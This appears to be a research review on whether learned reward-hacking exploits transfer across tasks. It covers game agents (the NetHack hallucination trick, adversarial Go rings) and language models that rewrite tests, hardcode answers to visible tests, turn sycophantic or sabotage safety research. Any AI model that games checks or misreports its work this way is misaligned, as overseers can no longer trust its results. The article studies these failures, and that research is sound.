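Two simulated robots independently learned much the same trick. Batra and colleagues' humanoid slid along on its hips, and a six-legged robot in a 2015 experiment by Cully and colleagues flipped onto its back and moved quickly without its feet touching the ground. The robots had different bodies and different training algorithms. The humanoid's algorithm used reinforcement learning, while the six-legged robot's was evolutionary.

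Both algorithms searched for many different ways of moving instead of a single best one. Batra and colleagues, for instance, asked for gaits covering every possible proportion of time that each foot spends on the ground, and had assumed that a proportion of zero was impossible. A gait that never uses the feet is not very surprising when the search rewards unusual movements and the simulator allows a robot to move on its back or hips. The two searches probably found similar gaps independently, much as the toy boat race produced its own version of the CoastRunners loop.

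### Could an agent carry the search with it?

The main objection to this account is that a frozen policy with a memory, such as a recurrent network, could still try different actions during an episode and keep doing whatever earned reward. In meta-learning, researchers train an agent on many tasks so that it learns how to adapt to a new one. A policy trained this way could, in principle, learn to search for exploits itself.

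Whether it would pay to search depends on the training distribution. Suppose there are now ten tracks, each with a paying loop in a different one of ten places. A searching policy spends a lap at each place in turn and stays when it scores. To keep the sums simple, moving between places takes no time. If the loop is in the kth place on its list, it wastes k − 1 of its ten laps and earns 3(11 − k). Over all ten tracks, this averages

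3 × (10 + 9 + … + 1) / 10 = 16.5

| Policy | Return when training uses one track | Average return when training uses all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Always circles the lagoon | 30 | 3 |
| Finishes the race | 10 | 10 |
| Tries the ten places in turn, lagoon first | 30 | 16.5 |

With one track, training does not favour the searching policy over the one that always circles the lagoon. With ten tracks, the searching policy earns the most reward of the three, and the policy-gradient update would reinforce searching like any other rewarded behaviour. If that policy were frozen and placed on a new track with a loop in one of the ten places, it would find the loop within ten laps. But on the track with no returning targets and a buoy that gives reward when bumped, it could circle all ten places without ever trying the buoy. Its search would be limited to the kinds of flaw it had encountered in training,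 unless it had learned something more general.

Memory alone doesn't seem to be enough to make agents search for exploits. The hide-and-seek agents had recurrent networks, as did the agents that Samvelyan and colleagues trained on StarCraft, yet the seekers needed hundreds of millions of games to start surfing. They had little reason to test the rules in each game, because the physics stayed the same when the layouts changed. Once a seeker had learned that surfing worked, it was better to surf straight away than to check. These agents are therefore only weak evidence about agents trained on environments whose flaws vary.

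Some evidence also suggests that agents can use memory to do more than react to the latest frame. Samvelyan and colleagues compared StarCraft agents with and without memory. It made little difference in a fairly easy battle but was crucial in a harder one, where three units had to keep retreating from five stronger opponents while shooting at them.

One of the five extra tasks in the hide-and-seek study comes closer to a search. An agent had to lock four boxes in a hidden order, and a box would lock only when its turn came. An agent that tries the boxes systematically and remembers the results needs at most ten attempts (4 + 3 + 2 + 1), all within a single episode. Agents that started from hide-and-seek learned this task somewhat better than those trained from scratch. But they had further training on the task itself, where finding the order was the intended way to earn rewards. The result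 suggests that training can teach some trial and error within an episode when the task calls for it. It doesn't show that a frozen agent would look for loopholes in a game where nobody had rewarded it for searching.

Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, discussed the hide-and-seek work with Quanta Magazine. He asked whether such projects aim to train agents for one niche, as evolution does, or to produce the ability to solve unfamiliar problems on the spot. An agent would need the second ability to search for exploits in new environments.

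The faulty-wall level suggests a way to test whether the search for exploits can move into the policy. Researchers could train recurrent agents on many levels, each with a different faulty wall whose fault is invisible until an agent touches it. They could then freeze the agents' weights and place the agents in levels with an unfamiliar flaw, such as a ramp that launches players into the air. If the agents found the new flaw and used it more as the episode went on, while copies whose memory the researchers kept erasing did not, the search would have moved at least partly into the policy. If the agents only touched walls, they would have learned to look for one kind of bug.

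## Which exploits did carry over to new situations?

The clearest examples come from the dungeon game NetHack and the board game Go. NetHack builds a new dungeon each time it is played, and agents used the same loopholes in one dungeon after another. In Go, an agent that had learned to exploit one superhuman program occasionally beat two others it had never played. In both games, the new setting had the same flaw as the old one and was fairly similar in other ways. There seem to be no reports of these agents using their exploits in a different game.

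### Hallucinating the Oracle in NetHack

A NetHack player explores a dungeon of more than 50 levels, fights monsters and collects equipment. The game generates most of this at random, so a player rarely meets the same situation twice. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) introduced software for training agents on the game, along with several smaller tasks. One of these is to find the Oracle, a character several levels down.

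Agents had made no real progress on this task without copying human games. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) gave a language model, Llama 2, pairs of the short messages that appear during play, such as "You find a hidden door", and asked which was the better sign of progress. They trained a small network to turn these preferences into a reward, then trained a PPO agent on a weighted sum of that reward and the task's own.

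The agent completed the task in about 30% of games. (Dharna and colleagues give 40%.) But it almost never left the first level, where there is no Oracle. It did the following instead:

1. It stayed alive, often for thousands of turns, until it met a monster called a yellow mold.
2. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, which made it hallucinate.
3. It found another monster and refrained from attacking it, even if the monster attacked first.
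4. Hallucination makes monsters change their appearance at random. When the monster looked like the Oracle, the software declared the task complete, because it checked only what the character looked like.

The agent had to leave the monster alive because the right disguise is rare. Küttler and colleagues count about 580 types of monster in the game. If each were equally likely on every turn, a single monster would look like the Oracle at least once in 100 turns with a probability of

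1 − (579/580)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.16

The odds depend on how the game picks disguises and how long the hallucination lasts, but an agent that killed every monster on sight would rarely have seen the Oracle.

Klissarov and colleagues don't describe a separate set of test dungeons. They used the software's default settings and probably changed the dungeon after every game, as Küttler and colleagues did in their main experiments. If so, nearly every game took place in a dungeon the agent had never seen, and the 30% is in effect a success rate on new dungeons. Because it is an average over ten training runs, we can't tell whether every agent succeeded about a third of the time or a few succeeded often and the rest hardly ever.

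The exploit needs a yellow mold, its effect on whoever eats it, and a check based only on appearances. The effect and the check are the same in every dungeon. NetHack also shows a yellow mold as the same coloured letter wherever it appears, so the agent didn't have to recognise it from a new angle or under different lighting.

Klissarov and colleagues also made a stricter version of the task, which counts success only if the agent isn't hallucinating. Agents trained on that version found the real Oracle, though less often than the original agents "found" the false one. Nobody seems to have tested the original hallucinating agent on the stricter task without further training, but it would almost certainly have failed, since it so rarely left the first level.

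Agents didn't always find the loophole during training. Those that received only the task's own reward never did, probably because they didn't survive long enough to meet a yellow mold and learn how to use it. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded their instructions to the language model, keeping nearly the same meaning, the resulting agents went down the dungeon to look for the Oracle as intended. The flaw was present in all these experiments, so its presence doesn't guarantee that another agent will discover it.

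### Points without progress

Some NetHack exploits don't depend on a rare monster. The goal of NetHack is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and escape with it. This happens so rarely that researchers usually use the game's score as the reward, which goes up when the player kills monsters, collects gold or descends. Dharna and colleagues report that in the 2021 NetHack Challenge, a public competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there.

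Camping of this kind should work in almost any dungeon, because every dungeon supplies monsters and the scoring rule never changes. This is an inference from the rules, as Dharna and colleagues give no figures for individual dungeons. It is also unclear how much the camping agents gave up by staying put, since an agent too weak to survive deeper down might camp even if the designers had rewarded only progress. Still, score can fail to reflect progress in this game, since expert players can win while keeping their score low.

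Klissarov and colleagues measured a similar exploit in their experiments. The player starts with a pet, which helps by fighting monsters. Agents trained on the score killed their pet 99.4% of the time, since this earns points and stops the pet from taking later kills from the agent. Agents trained only on the reward from the language model killed it 33.4% of the time, with large differences between runs, and still achieved a higher score. Killing the pet is a borderline exploit, because the rules allow it and nobody had told the agents not to. But it shows how reliably a habit can carry over when its cue is present at the start of every game.

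Dharna and colleagues describe a Minecraft experiment in which OpenAI trained agents to imitate videos of human players, then used reinforcement learning to teach them to make tools. The agents found that they could make an item appear without spending any materials by clicking on it in the recipe book and closing the inventory at the right moment. The item was useless, but the reward function counted it. The recipe book looks and works the same wherever the player is standing, so we expect this trick to survive a change of landscape, though Dharna and colleagues don't report a test of that.

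An agent that OpenAI pretrained only on the opening minutes of human games didn't fall into this trap. The researchers suspected it was already better at making basic tools properly, and so reached the larger rewards that real tools lead to.

### An attack on Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, a program that learned mostly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained agents, called adversaries, solely to beat KataGo.

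The adversary started with a random network and learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It was rewarded for winning and followed the rules, so the reward and the game were sound. The flaw was in KataGo's replies, which were part of the adversary's environment because they helped determine the next state.

One adversary learned to make KataGo pass too early. It secured a corner and left stones scattered across areas that KataGo seemed to control. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5% and passed. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer scoring rules, KataGo got nothing for areas that still contained enemy stones, so it lost. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, that is, picking each move without looking ahead.

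Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a move could still change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 test games against this version. The researchers trained a new adversary against the same version, and it found a different weakness. The new adversary set up a small group of stones, lured KataGo into building a ring around them, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before it lost the ring.

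The ring attack also worked when KataGo looked ahead. The adversary won 95.7% of games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions before each move, and 72% when it examined ten million. Yet the adversary was a poor Go player. An amateur on the research team beat it, and it ranked as a novice after more than 2,300 games on a public server.

### The same attack on other programs

Wang and colleagues ran the frozen ring adversary against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 3% to 12% for Leela Zero and 1.5% to 8% for ELF OpenGo. A novice playing ordinary Go would have practically no chance against either program, so even these few wins are good evidence that the exploit carried over.

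The low win rates could mean that most of the other programs lacked the flaw, or that they had it and the adversary was bad at exploiting it. Games played by humans support the second explanation. A Go expert on the team learned the ring attack from the adversary's games and played it without help from a computer. The expert beat Leela Zero, which was examining up to 100,000 positions per move, and won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that someone else was running on a public server. Other players have since used the attack to beat ELF OpenGo and several more programs.

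Leela Zero therefore had the flaw, and the adversary was limited mainly by its own policy. When it looked ahead, it predicted its opponent's replies with KataGo's network, which was often wrong about Leela Zero. Much like the scripted steering commands in the invented boat race, the expert showed that the flaw could still be exploited by adapting the method.

The programs probably share this weakness because they all learned by self-play, and two strong players rarely produce such rings. Training would then have given the programs little chance to learn to judge these positions correctly. Wang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the early passing, since games against the adversary look very different from self-play. They didn't compare the three programs' training games, so this explanation remains a plausible guess for the ring attack.

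Even different versions of KataGo had partly different weaknesses. Wang and colleagues began training the passing adversary against an older version and finished against the latest one. As the adversary specialised in the latest version, its win rate against the older one fell to about 22%. Yet without search, the older version lost every game to a program that placed stones at random. It no longer lost to random play under the rule against early passing, so premature passing was apparently the cause there too. The trained adversary was thus much worse than random moves at exploiting a similar flaw in the older, weaker version.

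### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded to the ring attack by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the attack was under way. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) examined this defence after further training, during which the share of such games rose to a few tenths of a percent. The table combines the results of both studies.

| KataGo | Adversary | Positions KataGo examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
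|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Passing adversary | No search | 99.9% |
| Original, with rule against early passing | Same adversary, frozen | No search | 0% |
| Original, with rule against early passing | Newly trained ring adversary | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Trained on ring positions until May 2023 | Same ring adversary, frozen | 32 | 0% (of 50 games) |
| Trained on ring positions until May 2023 | Ring adversary after more training | 4,096 | 47% |
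| Trained on ring positions until December 2023 | New adversary that gets KataGo to give away two stones repeatedly | 512 | 91% |

Both defences stopped the frozen adversary completely in these tests, but both failed once the researchers resumed looking for attacks. After more training, the ring adversary still won by capturing rings, though in a slightly different way. The defence had removed the familiar form of the flaw and left a variant. The attack in the last row doesn't use rings, and it worked less well than the ring attack when KataGo searched more deeply.

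The defence did increase the computation needed for an attack. Wang and colleagues used about 1,155 days of processor time on the extra training that brought the ring adversary back to 47%, and they think that training KataGo much more on such positions might eventually make exploiting it take too much computation. The 2024 results show that KataGo hadn't reached that point, even with more than twice as much training on these positions as the May 2023 version.

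### Running right in CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game that is often mentioned alongside these exploits, although its agent behaves differently. The agent starts at the far left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin at the far right. A program can generate as many levels as researchers want, so they can train an agent on some levels and test it on others.

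With enough training levels and time, standard algorithms learned a nearly optimal policy for all CoinRun levels, including those they hadn't trained on. Küttler and colleagues found the same pattern in NetHack when they trained agents on fixed sets of dungeons and tested them on 100 others. Agents trained on more dungeons scored higher on the unfamiliar ones, and with 1,000 or more training dungeons, training and test scores differed little.

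As with randomised simulators, variety in the levels doesn't help if something important is the same in all of them. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained agents with the coin in its usual place at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They could still run, jump and dodge enemies on unfamiliar levels, but they had learned to go right, which had always led to the coin in training.

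A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), shows why success rates alone can mislead, since an agent may get the coin without looking for it. After training on 100,000 levels, a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the levels with a moved coin. A baseline agent, which gives a rough idea of how often an agent gets the coin just in passing, got it in 55.50%. The researchers thought the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the small difference, and they saw that agent run straight past coins.

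Running right is a learned shortcut rather than a glitch. During training, the agent got the coin by crossing the level, as the designers wanted, and it exploited no error in the scoring or the rules. The problem appeared only when the coin moved. The agent still ran right but often missed the reward, whereas an exploit that transfers must keep earning it. This behavior is more like that of the Pong agent that followed its opponent's paddle than that of the boat that circled for points.

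A rough calculation shows how little pressure there was against the shortcut. Suppose a fraction p of the training levels have the coin in a random place, and an agent that simply runs right gets about 55% of those coins in passing. If we ignore deaths, an agent that looks for the coin gets all of them, so its advantage per level is

p × (1 − 0.55) = 0.45p

When no training levels have a randomly placed coin, looking for the coin earns no more reward than running right, even over 100,000 levels. When 10% of levels have one, an agent that always runs right misses 4.5% of the available reward, so training can start to correct the habit. The experimental results are consistent with this. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, agents missed the coin less often when more of their training levels had a randomly placed one. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained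 with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level learned to find coins anywhere in the level.

### When does an exploit carry over?

These cases suggest a rule: an exploit travels as far as the new setting shares the flaw and the policy can recognise the cue for using it. In symbols,

P(success) = P(flaw is present) × P(policy uses the flaw, given that it is present)

This equation is true by definition, so no experiment could refute it. It helps only if we can estimate the two factors separately. Otherwise we could explain any failure afterwards by saying the policy must have missed the cue. The table applies the equation to several exploits and to the CoinRun shortcut.

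| Behaviour and new setting | Was the flaw still there? | Did it still earn reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Eating the yellow mold, new dungeon | Yes, the same check | In about 30% of games |
| Ring attack by the frozen adversary, Leela Zero | Yes, a human expert used it | In 6% of games |
| Passing adversary, older KataGo | Yes, random play was enough | In about 22% of games |
| Q\*bert scoring bug, new number of idle steps | Yes, the same game | In 27% of games |
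| Moves that prevented fireballs, actual Doom | No | Almost certainly not |
| Running right, CoinRun with a moved coin | No flaw in training; going right no longer leads to the coin | Only when the coin was in the way |

The Doom and CoinRun results fit the rule easily, since the agents could still carry out their learned behaviour but the new setting no longer rewarded it. The Leela Zero result is the best support for the rule as a whole. The expert's wins show that Leela Zero had the flaw, and the frozen adversary's 6% win rate shows how far success can fall when the policy doesn't fit the new opponent. The same adversary won 72% of games against KataGo even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, so deeper search by Leela Zero can't account for most of the drop.

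Q\*bert fits the rule less well. The flaw was there in every evaluation game, but the network may have had no cue to recognise and may have triggered the bug when its usual movements happened to line up. An agent that never meets a yellow mold also can't start that trick, even if it would have recognised one. The rule should therefore include whether the agent gets a chance to use the flaw.

The passing adversary's failure against the older KataGo is also hard to describe as a missed cue, because random moves beat that version without any cue. The adversary had apparently learned a routine too specific to the latest version, and this routine prevented a much easier win against the older one. Evidently, a skilled exploit can transfer less well than a crude one.

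The rule predicts whether an exploit will earn reward, but not whether the agent will attempt it. The CoinRun agents kept running right even when this no longer got them the coin. An agent might likewise repeat an exploit in a setting without the flaw, as the Kangaroo agents may have done.

The NetHack exploits are less surprising given how the agents trained. If the dungeon changed after every game, training could reinforce only tricks that worked in many dungeons, much as in the invented example with ten flaws. The new dungeons came from the same distribution as the training ones. The frozen adversary won only about one game in 20 against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, which were outside its training distribution.

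## Do exploits learned by language models carry over to other tasks?

Some exploits carry over, mostly to tasks that resemble the training tasks and have a similar flaw. Language models that learn to cheat on one set of programming tests usually cheat more on others, though not on every task where they could. There are also reports of transfer to less similar tasks, such as from cheating on tests to flattering users, but these lack a comparison that would rule out ordinary training as the cause.

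Developers increasingly train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The prompt replaces the game screen, the answer replaces the moves, and the reward may depend on whether the model's code passes a test. A frozen language model can attempt any task written as text, so it is easy to test for transfer even to tasks very different from its training tasks. Interpreting the results is harder because the model usually gets no reward during the test, so researchers instead count how often it does something that would earn reward dishonestly.

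### From a number puzzle to programming problems

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a training task based on the game Countdown, in which a player combines a few numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The model receives one file containing the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and another containing a test that checks the answer. It returns both files and earns its main reward if the returned test passes. It can therefore earn this reward by solving the puzzle, changing the target to an easier one, or rewriting the test to accept any answer. A separate check against the original puzzle, which doesn't affect the reward, shows exactly when the model has cheated.

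The researchers first trained eight models directly by reinforcement learning, and only two learned to cheat. They then had the other six imitate about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, before the reinforcement learning. These were all the solutions that passed the test, including about 190 (1.2%) in which o4-mini had cheated. Some of these six models then learned to cheat within 100 training steps. One, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, eventually cheated on 96% of puzzles, but Llama3.1-8B still almost never cheated.

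To test transfer, Khalifa and colleagues ran trained models on two collections of programming problems, HumanEval and LeetCodeDataset, without further training. The models could see up to three tests per problem, and the rest were hidden. A second language model judged whether each solution was a cheat, meaning that it either copied values from the visible tests or returned a fixed answer that happened to pass them. The table shows the share of cheats among solutions that passed the visible tests.

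| Model | HumanEval, earlier stage | HumanEval, after reinforcement learning | LeetCode, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% (original model) | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% (original model) | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3% (after imitation) | 17% | 10% |

In one HumanEval problem, the trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to write a program that finds the largest number below n that divides n evenly. The visible tests used 3 and 7, and the right answer for both is 1. The model wrote a program that returns 1 for every n and added a comment that it was overriding the implementation to make the test pass.

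The new problems had the same flaw as the old ones. The model could see the test that decided its reward, and the prompt asked it to return edited versions of both the solution and the test. The prompts were also worded nearly the same way. Both named the files `solution.py` and `test.py` and said the model would be rewarded only if the test passed and the format was right. We therefore can't tell whether the models were responding to a visible test or to a familiar prompt. Rewording the prompts while keeping the same problems and tests would help to separate these explanations.

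Khalifa and colleagues argue that the models learned a general disposition to exploit rewards, because they cheated differently on the two tasks, rewriting the test on the puzzle and writing answers to fit the test on HumanEval. This is plausible, but the judge was instructed to look only for copied values and fixed answers, so it might have missed a model that rewrote the HumanEval test file. If so, the cheating on the two tasks was more similar than it appeared.

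The rates also depend on how many problems a model solves honestly. Suppose a model solves 60 problems honestly and cheats on 2, for a rate of 2/62, or 3%. If training damages its programming ability so that it solves only 10 and still cheats on 2, the rate rises to 2/12, or 17%. The researchers reasonably chose this measure so that a model that fails every test doesn't appear honest, but the number of cheats per problem attempted would be a useful second figure.

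Some of the rise might have come from training in general, which one experiment partly controls for. Khalifa and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same data but cut the reward for cheating by up to three quarters. With the largest cut, the model's cheating rate was 15% on HumanEval and 3% on LeetCode, compared with 38% and 14% with the full reward. About 23 points of the 35-point rise on HumanEval therefore depended on the size of the reward for cheating. The other 12 could come from imitating o4-mini's cheats, from the reward that cheating still received, or from ordinary training.

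The researchers already have a cleaner control, a model trained with the same reinforcement learning after they removed the cheats from the imitation data. This model hardly ever cheated on the puzzle. Its cheating rate on HumanEval would show how much ordinary training contributes, but they don't report it.

### From cheating on tests to flattery

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, report that exploits carried over between much less similar tasks. They studied three exploits: gaming programming tests, writing needlessly long answers, and sycophancy, which here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees. The rewards came from a reward model, a network trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers to score new ones.

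They trained a language model called the Hacker to get high scores from the reward model. A second network, the Auditor, learned to detect answers that had got their scores by exploiting it. For an answer y to a prompt x, the Hacker's training signal was

R(x, y) + 0.5 log A(x, y)

where R is the reward model's score and A is the Auditor's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the answer is genuine. An answer rated at 1 loses nothing, while one rated at 0.1 loses about 1.15 points. A further penalty stopped the Hacker from drifting too far from the model it started as.

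Training a Hacker only on code gaming raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy raised the code gaming rate from 4.2% to 28.3%. The starting rates match those of Llama-2-7B elsewhere in the paper, where standard reinforcement learning on each task raised sycophancy to 71.8% and code gaming to 60.8%. Training on code gaming therefore increased sycophancy by about 63% as much as direct training did, and training on sycophancy increased code gaming by about 43% as much.

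These tasks have different flaws. A program that returns the expected outputs exploits a visible test, while an answer that gives in to the user exploits a reward model that scores agreement more highly. Reusing one trick can't explain the rise, and there is no obvious similarity in wording either. If exploit training caused the rise, something more general than a trick carried over.

However, Beigi and colleagues compared the Hacker with the model before any reinforcement learning, not with a copy trained on the same programming problems with a reward that gaming couldn't increase. Such a copy might also have become more sycophantic, for instance if further training on code weakened its earlier training in how to handle disagreement. Similarly, a model trained on conversations might get worse at programming and fall back on copying expected outputs. Without this control, the results show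 that training on one task affected behaviour on another, but not that the exploit caused the change.

The Auditor's results also complicate the idea of a single habit of exploiting. An Auditor trained on sycophancy was fairly good at detecting length exploits, and vice versa. Given one exploit and one genuine answer, such an Auditor would rank them correctly about 75% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This fell to between 55% and 62% when either training or testing involved code gaming. Yet code gaming had the strongest effect on the Hacker's behaviour in other tasks. If the same kind of exploit had spread from code to conversation, we might expect the Auditor to detect it in both. This evidence is weak because the Auditor uses activity inside the reward model, not inside the Hacker.

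### A shortcut with a matched control

A simpler experiment includes the control that the Hacker study lacks. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained small language models on multiple-choice maths questions in which an answer's position revealed whether it was correct, so models were rewarded for choosing option A. It trained control models on questions without this bias, then tested both groups on 50 questions from MMLU, which covers many subjects.

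Biased versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on roughly 72% to 80% of the MMLU questions, compared with 24% to 32% for the controls. With only 50 questions per model, chance could shift these figures by several points, but even the smallest gap, 40 points, is more than four times its standard error. In one pair of Qwen2.5-3B models, the control chose A on 34% of the questions and the biased model on 82%. These were the strongest cases, and not every biased model kept favoring A on the new questions.

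Ordinary maths training can't explain the difference, since the control models had also trained on maths questions. The MMLU questions shared only the format of the training questions, not their flaw. If the correct answers are spread evenly over four options, always choosing A is right only 25% of the time. The models kept the habit without the reward, much as the CoinRun agents kept running to the right after the coin had moved.

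The study also reports results for a single test question with a harmful option. Moving the harmful text to a different position changed a biased model's rate of selecting it by about 84 points, but hardly changed the rate for the controls. Someone who saw only one version of the question might have concluded that the biased model had learned to prefer harmful answers.

Matched controls are important because reinforcement learning may encourage cheating even when nobody has planted an exploit. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a related model that had gone through additional reinforcement learning, on the same tool-use tasks. DeepSeek-V3 exploited the tasks 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9% of the time, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the field.

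The benchmark paper calls this strong evidence of an association between reinforcement learning and exploits, while the survey calls it suggestive and notes that it concerns one family of models. Comparing a trained model with an untrained one may overstate the effect of a particular exploit. R1-Zero's training may also have rewarded exploits that nobody noticed, so this comparison may not be free of them either.

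### Transfer that weakens with distance

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested how far cheating spreads from one set of programming tasks. They trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in programming environments that it could exploit over several turns, then measured its behaviour on three held-out sets of tasks. Two came from ImpossibleBench, which changes the tests of existing programming problems so that they contradict the instructions. No honest solution can pass these tests, so a pass is evidence of cheating, without the need for another model's judgement that the Countdown experiment had.

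The cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on the version based on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. It rose only slightly on the version based on SWE-bench, which asks models to repair existing software, and on School of Reward Hacks, a set of mostly written tasks that tell the model how it will be graded. One of these tasks asks for a thank-you note and awards points for words such as "grateful". A model can exploit that rule by repeating the words, but this flaw is different from a visible programming test.

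The result on School of Reward Hacks is hard to interpret because gpt-oss-20b already exploited these tasks often before the training, which left less room for an increase. Comparing the trained model with the original also doesn't show what the same amount of ordinary programming training would have done. Khursheed and colleagues did include a comparison with ordinary training when they measured lying. One model lied more often after training on exploitable tasks, but its lying also increased after training on ordinary bug-fixing tasks that nobody had deliberately made exploitable.

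Training against cheating also transferred unevenly. The researchers trained some models to follow written rules, including one against gaming evaluations. After training on exploitable environments, these models still learned to cheat on programming tasks, but they cheated on School of Reward Hacks about half as often as gpt-oss-20b did after the same training. In another experiment, the researchers kept rewarding the models for following the rules in single-turn questions, including some about not gaming a metric. This didn't reduce their cheating on the programming tasks.

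### Models that missed an available exploit

Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, give the most detailed account of failed transfer. They built the environments from which Khursheed and colleagues drew their training tasks, so the two studies aren't fully independent. They trained GPT-OSS 120b (a larger relative of gpt-oss-20b) and Kimi K2.5 on a wide range of exploitable programming tasks without telling the models about the flaws.

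The researchers tried to design the tasks so that no single exploit would work on all of them. Many flaws worked on only some of the tasks, so the models couldn't rely on one memorised trick. They learned to overwrite tests, read the expected outputs, and end a program before the test could run. GPT-OSS eventually found a more general trick, replacing the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reports success.

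The trained models attempted exploits more often than the original models on several held-out tests, including ImpossibleBench, School of Reward Hacks and a chess task against the program Stockfish. They sometimes invented new exploits. One held-out task measured whether a model would use more processors than it was allowed in order to speed up a long calculation. The trained model instead did the calculation before the timer started.

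In other environments, the models missed exploits that the researchers had expected them to find consistently, including one similar to some of the training tasks. In a maze task, a model could look through the files, find the program that calculated the reward and see how to exploit it. The models rarely looked, but when they did, they exploited it successfully. In a number-guessing task, the models also seldom explored enough to discover the most rewarding action, but used it when they did.

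The models' work suggested that they often tried the first exploit they came up with and then stopped. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that training gave the models a set of tricks and some tendency to use them, but much less persistence in looking for new ones. This fits the earlier rule that an exploit needs both a shared flaw and a cue that the policy recognises. In the maze, the flaw was present but the models seldom reached the cue. The researchers also mention more mundane explanations. A small penalty for long answers may have discouraged exploration, nearly all the training tasks involved software, and the training may have been too short.

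EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used a different method, training models on examples of exploits, and reached a similar conclusion. The training mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked. There were exceptions. For example, two of the models showed some ability to find one type of exploit only after the training. The exploits a model is able to use can also be quite different from those it uses unasked. When the prompt didn't ask for exploits, GPT-OSS still used them in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%.

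### An exploit tied to one sentence

The clearest failure to transfer occurred within the Countdown puzzle itself. In one experiment, Khalifa and colleagues added a passage to the training prompt saying that the environment had a loophole and explaining how to override the test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B learned to cheat almost every time. When the researchers removed the passage, both models almost stopped cheating, although the puzzles, files and flaw were the same.

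The passage seems to have cued the cheating. Every training prompt contained it, so training rewarded cheating only when the models had been told about a loophole. Researchers deliberately use this technique, called inoculation prompting, to keep a behaviour from spreading. A language model's exploit can therefore be as narrow as a game-playing agent's, even when the flaw is still there.

Khursheed and colleagues found a similar dependence on wording in a separate experiment. They rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems, and penalised it for answering the same requests written in plain language. Its rate of harmful answers to new requests in the maths style rose from 8% to 82%. The rate rose somewhat for requests rewritten as code, but barely for requests written as a scene in a story, although the training had not penalised that style. The researchers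 intended to reward this behaviour, so it wasn't an exploit, but it shows how closely a learned behaviour can follow the form of a prompt.

### Transferring the search for loopholes

A model trained to search for loopholes might also carry that ability to new tasks. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models to find loopholes in systems of rules. One set of rules came from historical regulations, and two others contained fictional and synthetic rules with planted loopholes. The score was recall, the share of known loopholes that a method found.

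Training directly on the synthetic rules gave a recall of 51.95%, and on the fictional rules 52.10%. The best model trained only on historical regulations beat both figures by more than 15 points, so it must have found at least about 67% of the loopholes in each new set. The loopholes differed between the sets, so the model can't have succeeded just by repeating a memorised one.

But direct training was a weak baseline on the fictional rules. Best-of-N sampling, which draws several answers and keeps the best, found 60.60% of the loopholes, so the historical model's lead over the strongest alternative may have been only about 6.5 points. On the synthetic rules, that lead was more than 14 points. These figures also come from the best of several versions saved during training, and picking the highest score tends to exaggerate performance, as it does in a simulator.

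The model in this study comes closest to the searching policy in the invented race with ten tracks. The historical regulations contained many different flaws, and the training kept closing loopholes after the model found them, so a policy that relied on one trick would soon have stopped earning reward. In the Countdown puzzle, by contrast, a model could rewrite the same test function every time. The model in this study learned to find loopholes in rules and then did so in other sets of rules, but the result doesn't show that a model trained this way would also cheat on programming tests.

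### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied exploits in programming environments that the company used to train its own models. They taught models about possible exploits, through either the prompt or invented documents, and then trained them by reinforcement learning. Models that learned to cheat also behaved badly in unrelated evaluations, for example by sabotaging safety research or cooperating with malicious users. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes the experiment and an attempt to reproduce it.

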